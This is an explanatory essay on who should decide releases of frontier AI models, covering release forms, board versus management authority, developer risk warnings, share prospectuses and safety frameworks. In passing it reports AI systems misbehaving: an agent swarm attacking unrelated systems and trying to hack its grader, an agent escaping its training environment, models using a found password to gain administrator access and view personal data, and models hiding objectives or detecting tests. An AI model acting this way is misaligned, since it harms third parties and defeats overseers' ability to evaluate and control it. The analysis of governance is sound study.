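# Who should hold authority over deployment decisions for potentially catastrophic AI systems

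## What a deployment decision is and who can make it

A deployment decision is the choice to put a trained AI model to use, and on what terms. A few companies make that choice for the most capable models, and some of them have said publicly that such models could help cause a catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that much of the danger could come from a small number of "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A company that goes ahead necessarily accepts some risk. The paper's example is a release that raises by 0.01% the chance that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. Most of the people who would bear that extra risk have no connection with the company, which is largely why its right to decide is disputed.

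The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Lawmakers and experts draw the boundary differently. California's 2025 law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets it at 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training run and later modifications. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power. A computing threshold is fairly easy to check but goes out of date as the technology advances. A capability test avoids that problem, but people can still argue over which models meet it.

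Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, vast economic damage or loss of human control over AI. California's threshold is lower than those words suggest. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

Discussion of catastrophic harm centres on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model might give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Attackers can also use models to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders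 can use the same skill, and it is unclear which side gains more. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities for this. It also found that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which makes it harder to base release decisions on test results.

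### Forms of deployment, from internal use to open weights

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access, from systems that outsiders cannot use to systems that anyone can download in full. Four categories are enough for questions of authority: internal use, access for selected partners, public access through a service, and open-weight release.

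Internal deployment makes a model available only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from development because the system is already doing useful work. The internal version can be riskier than the one customers later see. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. A company can switch such a system off at any time, but the effects are harder to undo, since the model may already have helped design its successor. Internal use also falls outside some legal definitions of deployment. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, although it places separate duties on large developers for internal use.

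With partner access, the developer picks the users. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a group including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase for defensive security work, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later extended the project to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The developer knows its partners and can cut them off, but Solaiman warns that it cannot fully monitor whether they share their credentials.

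Public access through a service lets ordinary customers use the model while its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, stay on servers the developer controls. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5, adding safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

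Within days, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for all customers, following a US government directive (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). About two weeks later, the government relaxed its controls and Fable 5 came back worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model quickly, but it cannot undo what users have already done with the model's answers. Other developers may have trained their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation.

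An open-weight release publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Researchers can then study the model closely, organisations with little money can adapt it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The safeguards are also easier to remove. Bengio and colleagues treat such a release as irreversible because websites can delete their copies, but people who have downloaded the weights keep their own, and the developer cannot make them install a fix.

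A developer can also end up at this end of the scale by accident. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer can therefore reverse a decision to host a model only if it has kept the weights secure.

Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing before deployment and keeping options for rollback and shutdown. Open-weight release removes those options, so anyone who wants a say in the decision must have it before the weights are released.

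### What authority consists of

Deployment authority consists of several powers that different people can hold. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divided decisions in organisations into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. They argued that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations survive partly by separating the people who ratify and monitor decisions from those who initiate and carry them out.

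Applied to AI models, the scheme gives a slightly longer list of powers. The power to propose covers putting forward a model, a set of users and a release date. If someone holds the power to approve, nothing happens until they agree, whereas a plan subject only to a veto goes ahead unless the holder acts. Someone else may be able to delay the release, perhaps by requiring another round of tests, or to attach conditions, such as the safeguards on Fable 5. The power to withdraw a model applies after release, and it does not exist for a model whose weights are open. Even a two-month delay may cost the company much of the release's value if a competitor is about to launch a similar model.

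Company charters and laws record who holds these powers formally. They are a poor guide to who gets their way. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real or effective authority, which is actual control over the decision. In their model a principal (say, a board) holds the formal right and an agent (say, the management) brings proposals. The board learns enough to judge the options for itself with probability *E*, and management does so with probability *e*. An informed board picks what it prefers. An uninformed board accepts the proposal of an informed management, because it might otherwise pick something worse. Management therefore gets its way with probability

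(1 − *E*) × *e*

without having any formal authority at all. To take invented numbers, suppose the board masters the material one time in five and management nine times in ten. The board's own judgement then settles 20% of decisions and management's settles 72%. In the remaining 8% neither side knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

How much this matters depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole write the board's expected payoff as

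*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to the board of its preferred option, *g*(*E*) is the cost of becoming informed, and *α*, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how well management's favourite serves the board on average. With *α* near 1, rubber-stamping does little damage. With *α* near 0 the board gives up most of the value whenever it defers. The result also rests on an assumption that the two sides' aims do not conflict too sharply. A board that suspected managers of hiding a serious danger would have good reason to refuse what they proposed, however little it knew itself.

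Aghion and Tirole identified several conditions that move effective control down the hierarchy, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and subordinates who report to several superiors. A release on a tight schedule is at least urgent. But a board that keeps closer control by vetoing often may learn less, because subordinates who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to investigate and sometimes less reason to report what they find.

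Effective authority depends on legal orders and how hard they are to obey, as well as on information. The June 2026 directive required Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals, but the company responded by disabling the models for every customer.

### One invented model, from training to release

Suppose a company in California finishes training a model called Heron. The company has a safety framework, which is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

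Heron's first deployment comes within days, when research staff start using it to write code and run experiments. The head of research approves this and the chief executive could stop it. The safety team can object, but it has barely begun its tests. No board member, outside evaluator or official takes part. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems in general will be used first inside the companies developing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of such use as limited.

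Six weeks later, the safety team reports that Heron gives non-experts real help with one step in making a pathogen. After such a finding, the framework requires extra safeguards before any release, so the team can in effect attach conditions to a release but cannot block it permanently. The chief executive may accept the report, ask for new tests or propose a change to the framework.

An outside evaluator on a three-week contract then finds a way around the new safeguards and recommends waiting. The contract gives the evaluator no veto, but if it is free to publish, it almost has the power to delay the launch, since going ahead would mean launching Heron despite a public objection.

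The chief executive approves access for thirty partners and proposes a public launch in ten days, ahead of a rival's. A board committee must ratify the plan and receives a summary four days before the launch. Its members hold a formal veto, but they have little time, know less than management and broadly share its aims. Aghion and Tirole would expect them to accept under these conditions. The members ask for identity checks on users who work with pathogens, management agrees, and they approve the plan.

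The company does not need any public official's approval to release Heron. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release, but does not make release depend on the state's approval. A federal official calls to ask for more time, and the company delays the launch by a week. A month after launch, a government agency orders the company to cut off one group of users. The company cannot tell those users apart from the rest, so it takes Heron offline for everyone.

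By then the chief executive has chosen the timing, the safety team and the committee have each shaped the conditions, and an agency that never approved the release has ended it. During the weeks of internal use, the head of research made the decision. Giving the committee a stronger veto would change one step in this sequence, and even there it would achieve little unless the committee also had the time and information to form its own view.

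### The candidates for authority

Proposals for who should decide start at different points in that sequence. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals on questions including who would govern. OpenAI's 2023 plan gave most of the work to the company's own teams, one of which would oversee frontier model development along with a Deployment Safety Board shared with Microsoft. The AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups relied on Congress, federal agencies and independent auditors, and wanted companies to demonstrate compliance throughout development.

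Solaiman accepts that developers are likely to understand their own systems best, but adds that a single organisation rarely has the expertise to predict a system's wider effects. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is acceptable. However, a legitimate regulator may still lack capacity. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling deployment.

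The main candidates are safety-focused developers, commercial management, governments and the exposed public, meaning the people who would suffer if a release went badly. Mandate, incentive and accountability are more useful for telling whether an actor is safety-focused or commercially motivated than reputation, which people often use to label whole companies. An actor's mandate is what it has a duty to do, its incentive is what it gains or loses when a model is released, and its accountability is who can dismiss, sue or overrule it. A safety-focused actor has a mandate and incentives that put preventing harm first. A commercially motivated actor gains income, market share or share value from a release.

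A single company can contain both kinds of actor, and one person can have conflicting incentives. The head of Heron's safety team has a mandate to prevent harm. If part of her pay comes in company shares, she also gains from a successful launch, and if the chief executive can dismiss her, she answers to someone who wants the launch to happen. A public body can also have a divided mandate, as when a ministry is responsible for both AI safety and the growth of the national AI industry.

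Some developers, including Anthropic, have tried to widen their legal mandate by organizing as public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This form gives directors legal protection if they delay a profitable release on safety grounds, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give safety, and commercial success still raises the value of the shares. It also does little to change accountability. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance these interests, so a member of the public whom a release puts at risk cannot sue on those grounds.

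## What developers say about catastrophic risk

Frontier developers have warned of catastrophe since at least 2023, in documents for very different readers. The best-known early warning was a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever among the signers. Sutskever was then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, which is probably why people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

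Later documents are longer, and they differ in what happens if a statement in them turns out to be false.

| Document | Intended readers | Consequence of a false statement | How specific the claims are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement (2023) | Governments and the public | Practically none, since it gave an opinion about priorities | One sentence |
| Executives' essays | The public, politicians, rival developers | Lost reputation; possibly a civil penalty in California | From general worries to dated forecasts |
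| Risk reports and system cards | Evaluators, researchers, officials | Possibly a civil penalty in California | Particular models, tests and routes to disaster |
| Share prospectuses | People deciding whether to buy shares | Buyers who lose money can sue | Many possible harms, mostly without dates or probabilities |

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it probably protects most forecasts.

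Securities law is stricter, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of newly issued shares sue the company, its directors and its underwriters over a material falsehood or omission in the offering documents. Buyers who have lost money will complain about a danger that the company left out or played down, but hardly ever about one that it exaggerated, so lawyers have good reason to list everything. A warning in a prospectus is therefore decent evidence that management considers a danger possible, but much weaker evidence that management considers it likely. For this reason, the news site The State of AI is only half right when it argues that legal liability gives a warning in a prospectus more weight than the same warning in an essay.

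Risk reports contain the most checkable claims. In these, a developer argues at length that the danger from its models is at a certain level, whereas a system card accompanies one model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, breaks the argument about sabotage by its own models into numbered claims, with evidence on matters such as training incentives. The August edition runs to 186 pages. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, with a formal model only for misalignment. (A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers intended.)

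Anthropic (2026) corrected a specific claim in its April report about Claude Mythos Preview three days after the report's date, clarifying that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system. Someone deciding on a release would want to know this and could not learn it from an essay.

### Two essays and a prospectus

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but gives two reasons for wanting one now. The first is that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei argues that this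 process, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

Amodei's other reason is an incident at OpenAI that also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The cost might be hundreds of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

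This forecast is specific for an essay, with a mechanism, a rough price and a window from March to September 2027. It is also hard to refute, because Amodei writes only that a swarm "could be capable" of such a takeover and gives no probability. If nothing happens by September 2027, that won't show the worry was mistaken. The argument also assumes that capabilities will grow while misalignment stays about as bad as it was in the incident. Plenty of evidence supports the growth in capabilities, but the assumption about misalignment is more doubtful, since the incident gave every developer a strong reason to work on the problem.

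In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman describe the benefits of AI, from new treatments to national security, and call it imperative to continue building smarter systems. But they warn that even if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If Altman and Brockman are right, some of the danger would remain even after that work had succeeded.

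OpenAI proposes a series of shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it doesn't propose where to set that limit or who would check compliance. Its warning is firmer on principle than Amodei's but less specific about events.

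Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors, the section on what could go wrong for investors, run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent. In the starkest passage, Anthropic writes that advanced AI in general could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy.

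Much of the risk disclosure in Anthropic's prospectus covers the same ground as Amodei's essay, but it focuses on harm to the business. Amodei wrote in September about damage to the internet and the economy. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the prospectus as warning that Anthropic's models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could bring "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and hurt the business. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that harms to other people appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. Disclosing such costs is more or less the purpose of a prospectus, but Chakravorti reasonably suggests that a public benefit corporation could publish a second statement about the risks to everyone else.

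The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and judged that the company was downplaying the danger "quite a lot" compared with its other statements.

The widest gap is over recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes in his essay that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since a company could need the goal and still pursue it carefully. But the essay suggests that Anthropic might give up the goal, which someone who had read only the prospectus would not expect.

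*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage from the company's prospectus about its growing reliance on its own models for research, including safety research. Anthropic writes that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. It also writes that some models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". In extracts quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), the company adds that flaws could compound from one version of Claude to the next, and that it might notice a significant acceleration in its own progress only afterwards.

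Amodei's essay mentions in passing that Anthropic had incidents of its own, and the company's prospectus gives the details. Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access and view someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. All this matters for release decisions because developers would base them on the same measurements that may be getting worse.

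### What other developers say

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have said less. On the day of OpenAI's statement, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI, and looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", VandeHei and Allen report. Neither remark describes a particular danger. A year earlier, days after OpenAI warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks, Suleyman announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

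Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI division, backed the direction of Amodei's September proposal. SpaceX's share filing had 38 pages of risk factors of every kind, compared with 93 in Anthropic's, although page counts are a crude measure of concern.

Meta has sounded less worried about catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, publicly dismissed for years the idea that AI threatens human survival, and the company renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence.

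Tone also varies within a single company. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026) described the company as optimistic about AI but "clear-eyed about the risks". By early September, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected recursive self-improvement within a few years and thought nobody was prepared for the consequences. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. The company's own safety assessment described the model as a significant increase in cybersecurity capabilities, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*.

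### Disclosure, marketing or lobbying

Critics and defenders explain developers' warnings about catastrophic risk as sincere disclosure, marketing, or a bid to shape regulation. Each explanation implies something about how the companies should behave.

If the warnings are sincere, the companies should sometimes give up money because of them, and their staff should say similar things when they have nothing to sell. There is some evidence of both. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent broke out of its closed training environment. Amodei has written that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The companies are the only source for these accounts, and six weeks is a short delay, but a firm that thought the danger was imaginary would have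 little reason to wait at all.

The evidence from staff is stronger. In September the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, with no time limit.

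An OpenAI researcher went further than either company in a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that slowing down will not be enough because models increasingly know when people are watching them and will seem aligned even when they are not. None of these people appears to have gained commercially by speaking. That supports their sincerity but not the accuracy of their numbers, which are personal judgements. Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon for offering too little information and no "receipts".

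The message changes a good deal with the audience, which weakens the case that it is sincere. Critics find Amodei guarded even in his essays. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay acknowledged the danger but avoided describing it plainly or calling for measures that require sacrifice. The September essay partly answers that objection by calling for a slowdown, which would require sacrifice.

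If developers' warnings were marketing, we would expect them to make the product sound powerful, cluster around share sales and be loudest in front of investors. The timing fits. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested a possible slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing". Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quotes an investor who said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

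Anthropic said less about extinction in its prospectus than its executives did elsewhere, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were marketing. Investors were also divided about whether the warnings helped. Some feared that they would encourage the White House to take a stake in the company, and one investment chief was far less worried about the end of humanity than about security failures that cost money. Investors bought about $81 billion of shares, which closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). So the warnings did not put buyers off, but it is unclear whether they attracted any. The evidence best fits a modest version of the marketing theory, in which Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, particularly among business customers.

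If the companies' warnings are a form of lobbying, they should come with proposals that hurt rivals more than the companies themselves, and they should emphasize dangers that serve the companies' interests. Amodei did propose legislation alongside his warning, and OpenAI proposed shared limits. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, experts and former government evaluators say that the companies appear to be setting the terms for their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, adds that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as military uses of AI.

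David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot.

Proposals for rules reveal little about developers' motives, because anyone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would also make them. Who would bear the costs is better evidence, but it is mixed. Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more on small firms wherever a law applies to them. However, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, without waiting for its competitors. *Governance of superintelligence*, written by OpenAI's leaders in 2023, called for "strong public oversight" of deployment decisions about the most powerful systems but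 opposed holding much weaker technology to the same standards, an exemption that would spare most startups.

A company can believe its own warning, gain customers from it and use it to lobby at the same time, and the record seems to fit that mixture best. The company's motives don't determine whether the warning is true. Tests and incidents that outsiders can check are better evidence of its truth, and the risk reports contain more of them than the essays do.

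### From warning to disqualification

VandeHei and Allen conclude from the November statements that the builders of AI "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control it in an unregulated race. Newport responds to the warnings with condemnation, treating Anthropic's words as a threat. People often go on to argue that if developers consider their models this dangerous, they should not decide whether to release them.

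That does not follow from the warning alone. A surgeon who says that an operation could kill the patient has not given anyone a reason to find a different surgeon. To reach the conclusion, one needs several more premises:

- The warning is roughly accurate.
- The danger falls largely on people who have not agreed to it.
- The developer's interests pull its decisions away from theirs.
- Someone else who could take over the decision would make it better.

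The surgeon's case differs from the developer's on the second premise, because the patient consents to the operation. Investors who read Anthropic's prospectus could likewise decide whether to accept the risk to their money, but other people had no comparable choice about the risk to themselves.

The prospectus also gives some support to the premise about interests. Anthropic warns that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company cannot lose more than it has, however much damage it does. Suppose a release would earn a company worth $1 trillion another $20 billion, with a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and costs $10 trillion in all. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, so the release looks profitable. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $100 billion, so the release is worthwhile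 overall only if it brings other people more than $80 billion in benefits. Managers who looked only at shareholder value could be honest about the 1% and still go ahead.

Supporting the last premise requires comparing developers with particular alternatives, and developers' statements about danger can't provide that comparison. A government, for example, might be slower, less informed or more eager to win a race with another country. Someone who believes this can accept all the developers' warnings and still want developers to decide.

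Disqualifying a developer from deployment decisions because it warned about risk would also punish candour. Anthropic already tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If a company could also lose its authority over releases because of such statements, a rival with an equally dangerous model could keep its authority by staying quiet. It makes more sense to base any transfer of authority on the danger of the model, as measured by people who do not depend on the developer's willingness to speak up.

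Amodei and Altman want limits that bind every frontier developer, so that a cautious developer does not lose its lead to a competitor. Their companies are not asking to be removed from deployment decisions, and a developer could still decide when to release its own systems within such limits.

Others draw the opposite inference, that the people who see the danger most clearly are best placed to decide. Developers do know their models unusually well, as the length and detail of the risk reports suggest, but this inference also has gaps. A developer can see a danger in general and still misjudge a particular release, and Anthropic's admissions about measuring alignment and noticing acceleration should lower confidence that it can always judge releases correctly. A developer must also be willing to act on its judgement when that is expensive, and the short delays of 2026 are encouraging but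 limited evidence of this willingness. And if embedded evaluators can see what employees see, someone else could make the decision using some of the developers' knowledge.

Even complete knowledge of the risks would not settle whether to release a system. Testing might show that a release carries a 1% chance of disaster, but not whether that chance is acceptable. Altman and Brockman accept something close to this when they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A developer could be the best available judge of how likely a disaster is and still have no special claim to decide whether other people should be exposed to that risk.

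## How stated risks become rules for release

Developers already decide how much danger other people should accept, mainly through their published safety frameworks. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Some laws now require a framework, but the companies still write the contents.

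### From a threat to a signature

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, the process of turning a risk into a release rule starts with a threat model, a specific account of how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. For example, in the threat model for chemical and biological weapons, a person with perhaps an undergraduate science degree uses the AI model to make and deploy a known type of weapon. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, a much higher bar than California's threshold of 50 casualties.

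The next step is to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes realistic. Here, a model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly" help such people. A second, higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise such a project would otherwise need.

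Evaluating whether a model has crossed the line is the weakest part of the process. In a February announcement, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company has responded by applying the safeguards whenever it is unsure.

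For known weapons, those safeguards include classifiers (separate models that block dangerous questions and answers), exemptions for vetted users, rewards for finding ways past the classifiers, and measures against theft of the model's weights.

The last step is sign-off. Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report and colleagues check it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans can go ahead. The policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between the two. After approving the report, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors.

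Risk reports appear every three to six months, so a release doesn't have to wait for one. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. For a model already in use internally, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. By then, staff may have been using the model for weeks.

### Who signs at three companies

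Companies revise these documents often, so any comparison holds only for the versions compared. OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
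| Who is merely informed | Board and Trust, unless marginal risk plays a major role | The board's safety committee, though the board can reverse a decision | Governments, for some serious unresolved dangers |
| If safeguards are missing | A duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise a published explanation of the decision | No deployment, with an exception for competition | No deployment until the governance body accepts the safety case |
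| Who may change the policy | Chief executive and officer propose, board approves after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, on the safety group's advice | The company |

In each case, the people who approve a release work for the company that wants it. OpenAI's board has the clearest written power to overturn a decision, but it would depend on management for most of its information.

OpenAI's rule on missing safeguards has a wide exception, so the table overstates how much stricter it is than Anthropic's. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is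 acceptable, and its own governance body decides whether the argument succeeds.

Anthropic makes some promises that don't depend on what its rivals do, such as keeping at least its present protections against known chemical and biological weapons. But Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it found it could not meet even these commitments.

### How Anthropic's pause commitment disappeared

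Anthropic's original promise was much stronger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public pledge not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until Anthropic had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic was to pause if a model was about to need the next level's safeguards and they weren't ready.

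The 2023 text also had an escape clause in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help in the defence. Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the clause to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then invest significantly in making the case for US government action. From then on, the promise to pause depended on how ordinary competitors behaved.

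Anthropic's other changes were smaller. Anthropic (2026) reports in its update log that a review of the policy's first year found several lapses, including a set of evaluations completed three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The new version doubled the testing interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is plausible, but it was also relaxing a deadline it had just missed. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the associated security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

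On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The company said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had mitigated the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold, kept only a much higher one, and turned the affirmative case into a recommendation for the whole industry. The timing looks bad, though Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which included some of what an affirmative case would have covered.

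Version 3.0 also dropped the language that implied a pause. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought every frontier developer should do. The second list included protecting model weights against theft by the best-resourced states. In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals. Version 3.0 also removed references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, but the omission looks odd after a year in which so many of the serious incidents involved hacking. Version 3.4 still has no threshold for hacking.

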